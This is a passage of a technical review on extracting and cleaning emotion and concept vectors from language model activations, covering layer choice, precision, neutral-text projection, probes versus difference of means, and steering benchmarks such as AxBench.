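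### Which layer

Early layers mostly reflect the words at a given point in the text, and later layers reflect more of what those words mean in context. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, and changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. The readings on the "terrified" vector differed clearly only in the later layers. When a user denied feeling an emotion, the reading at the emotion word was still positive in early layers but near zero in late ones.

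The team also compared the arrangement of the emotions at 14 layers. They found it relatively stable from the early-middle layers on, including at their main layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Hollowell tested the two-thirds rule in more detail on Gemma 2 27B, where the rule gives layer 31 of 46. At each layer, he computed the cosine similarity between every pair of the 171 emotion vectors and compared the table of similarities with the one for layer 31. He also counted how many of each emotion's ten nearest neighbors were the same as at layer 31, and correlated the first two principal components with human ratings. The figures are averages over groups of layers.

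| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Neighbors shared with layer 31, out of 10 | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | .887 | 6.93 | .465 | .229 |
| 12–21 | .898 | 7.09 | .476 | .245 |
| 22–26 | .978 | 8.82 | .685 | .272 |
| 27–34 | .999 | 9.76 | .735 | .646 |
| 35–40 | .998 | 9.55 | .735 | .729 |
| 41–45 | .949 | 8.47 | .648 | .646 |

The arrangement changes quickly over layers 22 to 26, then stays nearly the same from layer 27 to 34. Vectors made from the token embeddings, before any layer has run, already score .882, which makes the early figures of almost .9 less impressive.

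Layer 31 is therefore well inside the stable region. Comparisons with layer 31 favor nearby layers, but the human ratings provide a separate check. From layer 27, the correlation with valence levels off, and the correlation with arousal, which changed sign repeatedly in earlier layers, becomes reliably positive. Both correlations peaked after layer 31, valence at .749 in layer 34 and arousal at .74 in layer 38, compared with .720 and .67 at layer 31. But the rule fixed the layer in advance, which avoids inflating the result by trying 46 layers and reporting the highest correlation.

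The vectors can change between layers even when their arrangement is stable. "Afraid" could stay close to "scared" and far from "calm" while all three rotate together. A vector extracted at layer 27 may therefore not work for steering at layer 34, even though the two layers' similarity tables are almost identical.

The two-thirds rule is also less certain for other models. Van der Ben and colleagues found almost no valence on the first component at that depth in Gemma-4-E4B. Jeong compared four depths in the 24-layer SmolLM2. The average cosine similarity between emotions was .960 a quarter of the way through, .357 at the middle, .407 at three-quarters and .930 at the end. Jeong took the lowest similarity as the best separation and used the middle layer in all the other models. In the later study of twelve models, Jeong searched every layer for the lowest average similarity and never chose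 one deeper than 58% of the way through the model.

That search is hard to interpret because by then Jeong was subtracting the average over all 21 categories. The vectors therefore added up to zero. If they had equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine similarity would be −.05 at every layer, no matter how well the model separated the emotions. Only unequal lengths could make this average differ between layers. A check like Hollowell's, which compares the whole table of similarities across layers and tests whether the main result holds at several neighboring ones, is more informative.

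### How much the implementation matters

Jeong also tested how much the choice of procedure changes the result, using the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the "reading" procedure, the model processes existing short passages, and the vectors come from the last token. In the "generating" procedure, the model writes stories on request, and in the main version the vectors come from the token halfway through each story. The method used for Claude and Gemma is closer to reading, because its activations come from finished stories.

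For each version, Jeong computed the cosine similarity between every pair of about 20 emotions, which gives roughly 200 numbers. The table shows the rank correlation between two versions' sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that both versions rank the pairs by similarity in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation compares how similar the emotions are to each other in each version, not the vectors themselves.

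| Versions compared | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and generating, both at 16-bit precision | .091 | .355 |
| Generating with two different sets of eight settings | .019 | .033 |
| Generating at 16-bit and at 8-bit precision | .215 | .527 |
| Reading at 16-bit and generating at 8-bit precision | .409 | .325 |

The eight settings were:

- five prompt templates or one
- ten samples per emotion or one
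- always choosing the likeliest next token or sampling at random
- a limit of 256 or 100 tokens
- the middle token or the last
- the middle layer or the one with the lowest average similarity
- chat formatting on or off
- a neutral baseline or the average over all emotions

Changing them together left almost no agreement in either model, but with one fixed reading procedure, agreement between model families was .74 to .92. Two research teams that both report extracting emotion vectors "from generated stories" may therefore have measured very different things.

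The figures are much weaker evidence about the effect of any one choice. They come from only two models, and Jeong changed the eight settings together. One setting was the number of samples, and a vector made from a single story will contain a lot of sampling error. Even the version with more samples may have had little variety, because a model that always chooses the most likely next token should write the same story each time it gets the same prompt. That would leave about five distinct stories per emotion, so much of the disagreement could be noise.

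The comparison of reading with generating is confounded too, because the two procedures also use different texts, tokens, layers and baselines. For Mistral, the vectors from reading at 16-bit precision agreed better with those from generating at 8-bit (.409) than at 16-bit (.091). Lower precision is unlikely to have improved the vectors, so this also suggests noise.

Jeong also describes the second generating version inconsistently, listing it as running at 8-bit precision and identical to the 8-bit version in the third row, but elsewhere calling it 16-bit. If the two versions were identical, the second and third rows would match, but they don't.

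The preference for generating over reading in Jeong's earlier study is also doubtful. Generating gave a lower average similarity between emotion vectors in all seven comparisons, which Jeong interpreted as better separation. But random vectors have a similarity near zero, so noisier vectors would also look better separated. That study used ten stories per emotion for generating and three passages for reading.

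### Numerical precision

Storing numbers with fewer bits saves memory but rounds them more coarsely. Hollowell compared 16-bit with 32-bit extraction at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, using 40 stories for each of the 171 emotions. The average cosine similarity between the two versions of a vector was at least .99998, and the lowest was .9998. Running the 16-bit extraction on different hardware changed the vectors by about as much.

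Jeong's low correlations for 8-bit precision are compatible with this result. Eight bits are much coarser than 16, and the procedures also differ. Hollowell gave both versions the same stories, while in Jeong's test each version of the model wrote its own. A rounding error that changes one word can change everything after it, so the two sets of vectors probably came from different texts, with one token taken from each. Isolating the effect of 8-bit precision would require running the 8-bit and 16-bit models over the same finished stories.

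The type of 16-bit number can matter more than the number of bits. Hollowell used bfloat16 because float16, which covers a narrower range of values, produced invalid numbers at layer 31. Jeong had the same problem with float16 in the untuned Gemma-3 1B, from about layer 12 on. Invalid numbers are easy to detect, so researchers should check for them before averaging.

The choice of software made almost no difference when Jeong matched the layers correctly. Jeong extracted vectors from Llama 3.2 3B with two common libraries, and the average cosine similarity between the two sets was .999998. The libraries number the layers differently, so the same activation is number 11 in one and number 12 in the other.

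### What a study needs to state

In his replication on Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell lists each setting and marks whether he took it from the Claude study or had to decide it himself. For example, the Claude study doesn't give the number of its main layer, so he had to turn "about two-thirds" into a number. For someone else to repeat an extraction, a study should state:

- **Model:** the exact version, and whether it is a base or an instruction-tuned model.
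- **Texts:** the texts themselves or the prompts that produced them, the number per concept, any filtering, and whether the model received them as plain text or in a chat format.
- **Procedure:** whether the model read finished texts or wrote its own. If it wrote them, the study should also give the sampling method and the length limit.
- **Tokens:** which positions enter the average, and what happens to texts that are too short.
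- **Weighting:** whether each text or each token counts equally.
- **Layer:** its number and the total, whether the count starts at the embeddings or the first layer, and how and when the researchers chose it.
- **Comparison:** the full list of concepts behind the grand mean, or the neutral texts used instead.
- **Later changes:** any cleaning, and whether the researchers scaled the vectors to length 1.
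- **Computation:** the number format, the software version, and any adjustments the software makes to the model's weights when loading it.

Publishing the vectors also helps, because a model given the same prompts again will write different stories. Even with a complete list of settings, others can reproduce the original numbers only approximately. Hollowell released the raw and cleaned vectors for all 46 layers, so others can check his later analyses exactly.

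## Removing what neutral text has in common

Subtracting the grand mean leaves in any difference between one emotion's stories and the rest, even one unrelated to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that such confounds sometimes influenced the readings on their vectors, so they added a cleaning step, which some researchers call denoising. If a model's activations vary a lot along some direction even in text without emotional content, that direction probably represents something other than emotion, so they removed such directions from every emotion vector.

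### The projection

For one layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a set of emotionally neutral texts and record the activations.
2. Find the principal components of these activations.
3. Keep the first k components, where k is the smallest number that together accounts for at least half of the variance.
4. Subtract from each emotion vector its projection onto each of these components.

ṽ(e) = v(e) − [u₁ · v(e)] u₁ − … − [uₖ · v(e)] uₖ

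Here v(e) is the raw vector for emotion e, ṽ(e) is the cleaned vector, and u₁ to uₖ are the components, each with length 1. The quantity in each pair of square brackets is how far v(e) extends along one component. Every emotion vector loses the same k directions, but some lose much more of their length than others.

The principal components of neutral text describe how the neutral texts differ from each other, because the calculation normally subtracts their average first. Projecting them out therefore removes kinds of variation that neutral text shares with emotional text. Using neutral text as the baseline, by contrast, shifts every emotion vector by the same amount.

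In the worked example, the vectors were (2, 3, −1) for "happy", (−2, 0, −1) for "sad" and (0, −3, 2) for "calm". Suppose neutral texts differ mainly in the second entry, so that the single component (0, 1, 0) accounts for more than half of their variance. "Happy" extends 3 units along it. Subtracting (0, 3, 0) leaves (2, 0, −1), and the squared length falls from 14 to 5, a loss of 64%. "Calm" becomes (0, 0, 2) and loses 69%, while "sad" doesn't change at all. The cosine similarities change as follows:

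| Pair | Raw | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and calm | −.82 | −.45 |
| Happy and sad | −.36 | −.60 |
| Sad and calm | −.25 | −.45 |

Before cleaning, the emotion most opposed to "happy" was "calm". Afterwards it is "sad".

### When it helps and when it removes signal

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the second entry represents. Suppose it tracks sentence length, and the writer used longer sentences in happy stories than in calm ones. In that case, the raw vectors for "happy" and "calm" looked like near opposites mostly because of sentence length, and the cleaned vectors are better.

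Cleaning also makes readings on new text steadier. If the second entry of the activation rises by 2 from one token to the next while the emotion stays the same, the reading with the raw "happy" vector rises by 1.6, but the reading with the cleaned vector doesn't change. Apart from a constant factor, reading a text with a cleaned vector gives the same result as removing the neutral components from the text's activations and then using the raw vector.

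Suppose the second entry represents how energetic a text is. Neutral texts differ in energy: a brisk exchange about a delivery time has more than a slow explanation of how to store onions. Happiness and calm differ in energy too, so the projection deletes a real difference between them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Neutral text also varies in politeness, urgency and formality, all of which plausibly vary with emotion.

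The step also can't remove a confound that hardly varies in neutral text. Slack jaws are common in Claude's "surprised" stories but presumably rare in neutral conversations, so no leading component will represent them. The same applies to any other writing habit specific to emotional fiction.

### Small changes in Gemma 2 27B

Sofroniew and colleagues report in a footnote that the projection reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in their readings, and that their qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors. This is reassuring about the main results for Claude, but the footnote gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how large the reduction was.

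Hollowell gives figures for both versions in his replication on Gemma 2 27B. At his main layer, the projection removed 18% of the variance (here, the sum of squared lengths) of the 171 vectors. A vector that loses 18% of its squared length has a cosine similarity of .91 with its raw version, so the typical vector changed direction only moderately.

Still, 18% is far more than chance would produce. Gemma's activations have 4,608 entries, so removing that much would take about 830 random directions, and Hollowell's 500 neutral dialogues yield at most 499 components. The raw emotion vectors therefore overlap with the main directions of variation in neutral text. This could mean that the vectors contain a lot of unrelated material, or that emotion and neutral variation partly share the same directions. In his later study of six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell suggests that the removed components most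 likely represent word frequency, length and formatting, but notes that he didn't measure this.

Agreement with human ratings improved slightly after cleaning. The correlation between PC1 and valence rose from .681 to .720, and the correlation between the second component and arousal rose from .619 to .668. Only 45 emotions had human ratings. When Hollowell resampled them, the 95% intervals for the correlations after cleaning were .54 to .85 for valence and .48 to .80 for arousal. The gains of .04 and .05 are small compared with the width of these intervals. Because both versions use the same emotions, the gains could be more certain than the intervals suggest, but Hollowell gives no interval for the difference.

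Hollowell's cleaning step can't have produced the arousal axis in Gemma, because the raw vectors already have an arousal correlation of .62. The step therefore doesn't explain why Hollowell found this axis when Sun and colleagues found no single component that tracked arousal well in three other models.

Most of the later study's results also hold without cleaning. For example, Hollowell fitted a rotation that maps emotion vectors from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter one, and tested it on emotions he had left out of the fit. The mapped vector was closest to the same emotion's vector in the larger model for all 171 emotions with cleaned vectors, and for 170 with raw vectors.

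One result did depend on cleaning. Hollowell multiplied each emotion vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it promotes, a method called the logit lens. He then ranked the emotion's own word among all 256,000 tokens. His standard for readability was a rank below 10,000. After the first layer of each 2- and 9-billion-parameter model, the median rank with cleaned vectors was between 3,700 and 5,100. With raw vectors, the median was 14,800 in the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter model but still below 10,000 in the other three.

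### Larger changes in the token embeddings

Cleaning mattered much more for the vectors that Hollowell built from each model's token embeddings alone. For these he computed new components from the embeddings of the neutral dialogues. Three components accounted for half of the variance in every model. The table gives the correlations with human ratings for the untuned models, and those for the instruction-tuned versions differ by at most .024.

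| Model | Valence, raw | Valence, cleaned | Arousal, raw | Arousal, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | .030 | .485 | .195 | .125 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .063 | .507 | .315 | .150 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .378 | .479 | .282 | .179 |

In the two smaller models, the first principal component (PC1) is almost uncorrelated with valence until the vectors are cleaned. The raw vectors may still contain information about valence, because PC1 follows whatever varies most. Suppose word frequency accounts for 40% of the variation among the raw vectors and valence for 30%. PC1 will then follow word frequency. If we remove word frequency, valence accounts for half of the remaining variation and becomes PC1, although the vectors contain no more information about it than before.

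It is unclear why the raw vectors do better in the largest model. Hollowell suggests that generic directions may be weaker in that model, or that valence may account for more of the variation in its embeddings, but he tested neither explanation.

The correlation with human arousal ratings, by contrast, weakened in all six models. The removed components may have carried some of the arousal information, as in the example of the energetic texts, or the second component may represent something different before and after cleaning. None of the arousal correlations after cleaning is distinguishable from zero, so they offer little to interpret. But the decline shows that the projection doesn't automatically raise agreement with human ratings, which makes the gains elsewhere more credible.

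### Very large changes in two Qwen models

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) ran most of their tests with both raw and cleaned vectors. They used two small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They computed the vectors from 7,417 GoEmotions comments, each labeled with one of eight emotions, and the neutral components from 12,810 neutral comments in the same collection. For each emotion, they subtracted the average of the other seven.

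They compared the two versions in four ways:

- **Emotion recognition:** the probability that a vector gives a higher reading to a comment with its emotion than to one with another emotion, averaged over all layers and emotions. Chance is .5.
- **Valence alignment:** the cosine similarity between a valence vector, made by subtracting the average of four unpleasant emotions from the average of four pleasant ones, and a sentiment direction made from texts labeled positive or negative.
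- **Sentiment classification:** the accuracy of a classifier that predicts whether a text is positive or negative from its readings on the eight emotion vectors.
- **Steering:** how far adding the valence vector moves the model's answer from "negative" toward "positive", in units of log-probability. The figures are for the strongest setting, where the added vector is 5% as long as the activation.

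| Test | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | .616 | .883 | .611 | .891 |
| Valence alignment, tweets | .076 | .717 | .166 | .664 |
| Valence alignment, film reviews | .041 | .599 | .232 | .551 |
| Sentiment classification, tweets | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Sentiment classification, film reviews | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
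| Steering, tweets | .112 | .393 | .276 | 1.214 |
| Steering, film reviews | .101 | .799 | .342 | 1.208 |

Cleaning turned poor emotion detectors into good ones and made steering 3.5 to 8 times as strong. Khan and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions. At every steering strength, the most effective of these had a stronger effect than the raw valence vector but a weaker one than the cleaned vector. Someone who tested only the raw vector might have concluded that it was no better than a random direction.

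The neutral activations may explain why the difference is so large. At the layers the researchers chose for most of their tests, a single component accounted for 99.7% of the neutral variance in the smaller model and 99.1% in the larger one. Even a small overlap with such a dominant component heavily distorts a vector's readings. If just 1% of a vector's squared length lies along a component that holds 99% of the variance, that part causes at least half of the variation in the vector's readings on neutral text, because the other 99% lies along components that together hold only 1% of the variance.

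The overlap was probably much greater than 1%. In the smaller model, cleaning multiplied the valence vector's alignment with sentiment by 9 for tweets and 15 for film reviews. If the sentiment directions contain little of the dominant component, the part left after cleaning made up only about 1% of the raw valence vector's squared length. This also explains the steering results, because the researchers scaled the raw and cleaned vectors to the same length, and most of a raw vector's length lies along a direction that has little to do with sentiment.

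Yet sentiment classification was slightly less accurate after cleaning in all four comparisons. A trained classifier can remove the dominant component itself, because its eight readings contain that component in different proportions and can be weighted so that it cancels. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they trained classifiers to correct the model's own sentiment judgments. Raw readings gave slightly higher accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but the difference never exceeded 0.3 percentage points. Cleaning therefore matters most when researchers use a vector on its own to read an emotion or to steer.

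The comparison somewhat favors the cleaned vectors, because Khan and colleagues chose the layers for the later tests based on how well the cleaned vectors recognized emotions. This doesn't affect the emotion recognition results, which are averages over all layers. The cleaned vectors had no similar advantage in tests that removed the emotion directions from the model's activations.

Khan and colleagues don't identify the dominant component, but it may reflect the length of the comment. Language models often produce an extremely large activation at the first token of a text. Khan and colleagues averaged over every token, so this activation would affect the average more in a short comment than in a long one. Skipping the first 49 tokens, as in the Claude and Gemma studies, would avoid the problem. Those studies also balanced their topics across emotions. Either difference, or the choice of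 model, could leave less for the projection to remove, so the gains in Qwen are a poor guide to what cleaning would achieve with balanced stories in a large model.

Comparing emotion readings only with chance doesn't show how much cleaning the vectors contributes. In *Reading Between The Lines*, for example, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) adapted the Claude method to compare real witness testimony with simulated testimony. The emotion readings over the course of the real and simulated testimony had an average correlation of .148, higher than in any of 1,000 comparisons with the time order shuffled. This suggests that the readings carry some signal, although the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Measuring what the cleaning adds would require repeating the analysis with both cleaned and uncleaned vectors.

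### The 50% threshold

The 50% threshold is mathematically arbitrary, and its effect depends on how the variance is distributed. If the first four components account for 30, 15, 10 and 5% of the neutral variance, a threshold of 40% removes two of them, 50% removes three and 60% removes all four. If the first component accounts for 99%, all three thresholds remove only that one. Khan and colleagues note that any threshold from 30 to 70% would have selected the same single component at their chosen layers. They didn't test whether a different threshold would have changed their choice of layers, or carry out a full comparison of thresholds. Hollowell used the Claude study's 50% threshold unchanged.

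The threshold applies to the neutral text, so it doesn't limit how much of an emotion vector the projection can remove. With the same 50% threshold, the projection removed 18% of the variance in Gemma's vectors and, by the estimate above, about 99% of the squared length of one of Qwen's.

A higher threshold is more likely to remove some of the emotion signal. The first few components represent the largest differences between neutral texts, which are likely to be crude ones such as length or format. Later components represent subtler differences, some of which may be closer to emotion, such as how warm or impatient a speaker sounds. Running the analysis at 30, 50 and 70% takes very little extra compute once the activations are available. A main result that appears at only one of these thresholds deserves little confidence.

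### Which neutral text

The Claude study used neutral dialogues between a person and an AI. It published the prompt but not the dialogues, so Hollowell had the same version of Claude write 500 new ones, five for each of the 100 story topics, and screened them for emotional content. He then changed the speaker labels from "Person" and "AI" to "Human" and "Assistant", as the original study had done. Van der Ben and colleagues used neutral stories instead, and Khan and colleagues used neutral Reddit comments.

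These choices suit somewhat different purposes. Neutral text in the same form as the emotional text varies in many of the same ways, such as narrator and tense in stories, so it is better for removing confounds introduced during extraction. Neutral text that resembles the text researchers want to read later is better for steadying those readings. Dialogues suit vectors meant to monitor an assistant's conversations, but they contain little of the variation among works of fiction. A mixture of both kinds would serve both purposes but would remove more directions. None of these studies cleaned the same vectors with two kinds of neutral text, so we don't know how much the choice matters.

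Researchers can check whether supposedly neutral components contain emotion by reading the neutral texts that score highest and lowest on each one. If the texts at one end are curt replies and those at the other are cheerful ones, removing the component will probably remove some emotion signal. Researchers can also compute each component's cosine similarity with the emotion vectors' valence and arousal axes. Hollowell has released the removed components and the neutral activations for all six Gemma models, so anyone could do this for his vectors.

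### How much neutral text

Van der Ben and colleagues used 40 neutral stories, Hollowell used 500 dialogues, and Khan and colleagues used 12,810 comments. The amount needed depends on how much more variance the leading components explain than the rest. A component that explains 99% of the variance should be easy to find in a few dozen texts, so Khan and colleagues probably didn't need most of their comments to find it. When the variance is spread over many components of similar size, a small sample will estimate their directions poorly.

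With 40 texts, one unusual story can produce a component of its own. The main danger is probably that the projection misses part of the variation it was supposed to remove. It is less likely to delete emotion by accident, since a random direction accounts for a tiny fraction of a vector with thousands of entries.

Hollowell tested the effect of sampling by redrawing his neutral dialogues and repeating the cleaning. Broad results were stable. In both 27-billion-parameter models, the layer at which emotion words become readable through the logit lens was the same in all 500 redraws. Finer results, such as the ranking of emotions by how far instruction tuning had moved them, were less stable in the smaller models. In the largest model, "vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" stayed in the top ten in at least 99.9% of 1,000 redraws, but in the smaller models "vindictive" and "vengeful" made the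 top ten in only 42 to 66% of redraws.

Estimates of sampling error often leave out the variation that comes from the choice of neutral texts. Hollowell, for example, resampled the stories but kept the removed components fixed. A full estimate would require resampling both the stories and the neutral texts each time. It still wouldn't show which components would be removed if the neutral texts were stories.

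### Reporting both versions

The effect of cleaning ranges from slight to decisive, so a study should report its main results for both raw and cleaned vectors. It should also state how many components it removed and what share of its squared length each vector lost, because an average can hide large differences. In the worked example, "calm" lost 69% and "sad" lost nothing. For steering, the study should scale both versions to the same length, or the cleaned vector will look weaker just because it is shorter.

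Researchers should choose raw or cleaned vectors as the main version in advance, so that they can't pick whichever agrees better with human ratings. If both versions support a conclusion, the details of the cleaning matter little. If only the cleaned vectors do, as with valence in Gemma's smaller embedding tables, the next step is to find out what the removed components represent. A result that appears only with raw vectors may come from a confound or from a real part of the emotion that neutral text shares.

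Raw vectors are better suited to some questions. Hollowell used them to compare how untuned and instruction-tuned models respond to his 500 neutral dialogues. Cleaned vectors are perpendicular to the main directions in which those dialogues vary, so their readings would have left out much of the variation he wanted to compare.

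## Other ways to compute or clean a direction

The difference of means is the simplest of several ways to turn two groups of activations into one direction. The alternatives either combine the same activations differently or clean them first. The choice depends largely on whether researchers want to read a concept or steer the model toward it, because the best direction for one is often not the best for the other.

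### What a classifier finds

A logistic-regression probe is a classifier that estimates the probability p that an activation h comes from a text expressing the concept:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and researchers then use w as the concept vector. But w is fitted only to separate the two groups, so it can have large weights on entries that contain no information about the concept.

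Suppose an activation has two entries, and fear adds 1 to the first while calm subtracts 1 from it. Sentence length adds the same amount to both entries: −3 for short sentences, 0 for medium ones and 3 for long ones.

| Text | Short sentences | Medium sentences | Long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | (−2, −3) | (1, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Calm | (−4, −3) | (−1, 0) | (2, 3) |

The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is what changes with the emotion. But used as a detector with a cutoff at zero, it gets two of the six texts wrong, because the short frightened text has a first entry of −2 and the long calm text has one of 2. A classifier can separate all six by subtracting the second entry from the first, which gives 1 for every frightened text and −1 for every calm one. Its weight vector is (1, −1), with half of the squared length in the second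 entry, which depends only on sentence length. Steering with this vector would make the text more frightened but would also shorten the sentences.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain recordings in 2014. They correct it by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of entries varies together. For the six texts above, the matrix has rows (7, 6) and (6, 6). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the direction of the difference of means.

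*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this remedy to two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was .82 and .84 in the two models for the probe weights, but .99 for both the corrected weights and the difference of means. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training data, so probes trained on separate texts would probably be even less similar.

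The choice between a probe and the difference of means also matters for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment across layers and models. In 59 of 60 combinations, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. For sentiment, a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matched texts for probing and steering.

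Some emotion researchers nevertheless steer with probe weights. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a logistic-regression probe for each pair of emotions in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct and uses the weights, scaled to length 1, as steering vectors. How much it matters to use probe weights instead of the difference of means depends partly on the training settings. Researchers usually penalize large weights, and a strong enough penalty turns the weights toward the difference of means.

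### Correcting for correlated noise

Researchers can also get a direction like the classifier's without training one, by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations of the two groups. In the example, this turns (2, 0) into (2, −2), the classifier's direction. Language model researchers call a version of this mass-mean probing. Whitening gives the same readings by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and then taking the difference of means. The neutral-text projection is cruder because it removes a few high-variance directions completely, instead of giving every direction less weight the more it varies.

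The correction helps only if the noise affects activations the same way in new text. Suppose that in news articles, sentence length affects only the second entry. An article that expresses fear in long sentences then has the activation (1, 3). The plain vector still gives a positive reading, but the corrected one gives a negative reading because it subtracts noise that isn't in the first entry.

The matrix is also hard to estimate. For activations with 4,608 entries, it contains about 10.6 million distinct numbers, and it has no inverse if there are fewer texts than activation entries. The usual solution is to add a constant to its diagonal, which moves the result back toward the plain difference of means. A study with 171 emotions could pool the variation within each emotion, so that all 205,200 stories contribute to one matrix. Linear regression on yes-or-no labels, with a penalty for large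 weights, gives the same direction as the correction with this added constant. The 512-concept comparison described below therefore effectively includes this method, but it covers only steering and doesn't show how well the correction works for reading.

### Principal components of paired differences

Another method subtracts one text's activations from another's, repeats this for many pairs, and takes the first principal component of the differences. Researchers don't need to know which text in a pair expresses the concept, because swapping the texts only reverses the sign of the difference, which leaves it on the same line. They need a few labels at the end to decide which direction along that line represents the concept, such as "afraid".

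The result depends heavily on how we pair the texts. If we pair frightened and calm texts of the same sentence length, every difference is (2, 0) or (−2, 0), and the method finds the right direction. If we instead pair every frightened text with every calm one, in random order, the first component is about (0.76, 0.65). This is close to the direction of sentence length, which changes both entries equally. The method finds whatever differs most within pairs, so it works better on matched scenarios, like those of Wang and colleagues, than on unrelated texts.

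### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine looks for the direction to which a nonlinear classifier is most sensitive. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Fit a model that predicts an activation's label from the labels of similar activations.
2. For each training example, calculate the gradient g, which shows how the prediction would change if each entry increased slightly.
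3. Average the products g gᵀ over all examples. The result is a matrix M that records which directions affect the predictions most.
4. Use M to redefine similarity, so that differences along those directions count more, and repeat from step 1.

The concept vector is the leading direction of M after the last round. Like a probe, the method uses whatever predicts the label, so noise that correlates with the label can presumably distort the result too.

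In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used recursive feature machines to extract vectors for hundreds of concepts. They found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. Detectors built from the extracted concepts recognized hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that judged the text directly.

### AxBench, a comparison on 500 concepts

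*AxBench* compares many methods on the same data, using two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters). For each of 500 concepts, the training set had 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. The researchers tested detection on about 72 more texts per concept, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense.

The steering test added the vector while the model responded to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is again scored as a ranking probability, with chance at .5.

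| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | .942 | .239 |
| Linear probe | .940 | .098 |
| ReFT-r1 | .938 | .543 |
| Asking a language model (detection) or prompting (steering) | .929 | .894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled texts | .917 | .157 |
| Word counts | .914 | – |
| Principal component of random-pair differences | .712 | .127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | .695 | .165 |
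| Principal component of texts with the concept | .652 | .105 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make text containing it more likely when the vector is added to the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an activation using a few active features out of many thousands, each with its own direction.

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well, as we would expect from the two-dimensional example. Using labeled texts to choose autoencoder features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The researchers paired texts at random, including texts from the same group, so the poor result for random-pair differences is weak evidence about how carefully matched pairs would perform.

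The detection scores are less informative than they look. A method that only counts words, without using activations, scored .914, so vocabulary alone is enough for much of the test. Also, GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote those without it, so a detector could get some of its score by recognizing the writer. The difficult test texts, which also came from GPT-4o mini, limit this advantage but don't eliminate it.

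In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly revise the result for sparse autoencoders. They chose features by how well the features matched user-assigned tags, such as "baseball", on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. When they tuned the strength separately for each feature, steering the 9-billion-parameter model came close to *AxBench*'s score of about .6 for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still fell short of prompting.

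This suggests that poor feature descriptions were a large part of the problem in *AxBench*, but it doesn't show that autoencoder features steer better than a difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching pairs of features and tags, at most 50 for each forum. A researcher who starts with a particular concept, such as "vindictive", can't choose it to suit the available features. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their scores with *AxBench* scores for other concepts. Their concepts may be easier, because prompting also scored higher with the new tags.

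### A comparison on 512 concepts

The largest comparison that includes moods starts from Beaglehole and colleagues' benchmark, which has 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, experts, personas and people who love a particular place. Each concept has 400 training prompts that ask for thoughts on a general statement, and half of them begin with an instruction to adopt the concept.

Davarmanesh and colleagues ran five methods on these data in Llama 3.1 8B. The result depends on which of the four formatting tokens at the end of the prompt supplies the activations. The original study always used the third, but Davarmanesh and colleagues used the token that attended most to the instruction at each layer. The table gives the average steering success.

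| Method | Third token, all concepts | Chosen token, all concepts | Chosen token, moods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 49.3% | 78.2% | 99.0% |
| Difference of means | 42.1% | 74.4% | 97.8% |
| Principal component of paired differences | 40.9% | 73.8% | 97.6% |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% | 98.0% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | 96.5% |

Choosing the token improved the difference of means by 32 percentage points. Replacing the difference of means with a recursive feature machine added only 4 to 7 points on average, and about 1 point for moods. Linear regression, which is equivalent to the covariance correction, had the lowest score in every column, as expected if the correction suits reading better than steering. Principal components did well here, probably because every pair contained one prompt with the instruction and one without, so the instruction's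 effect dominated the differences.

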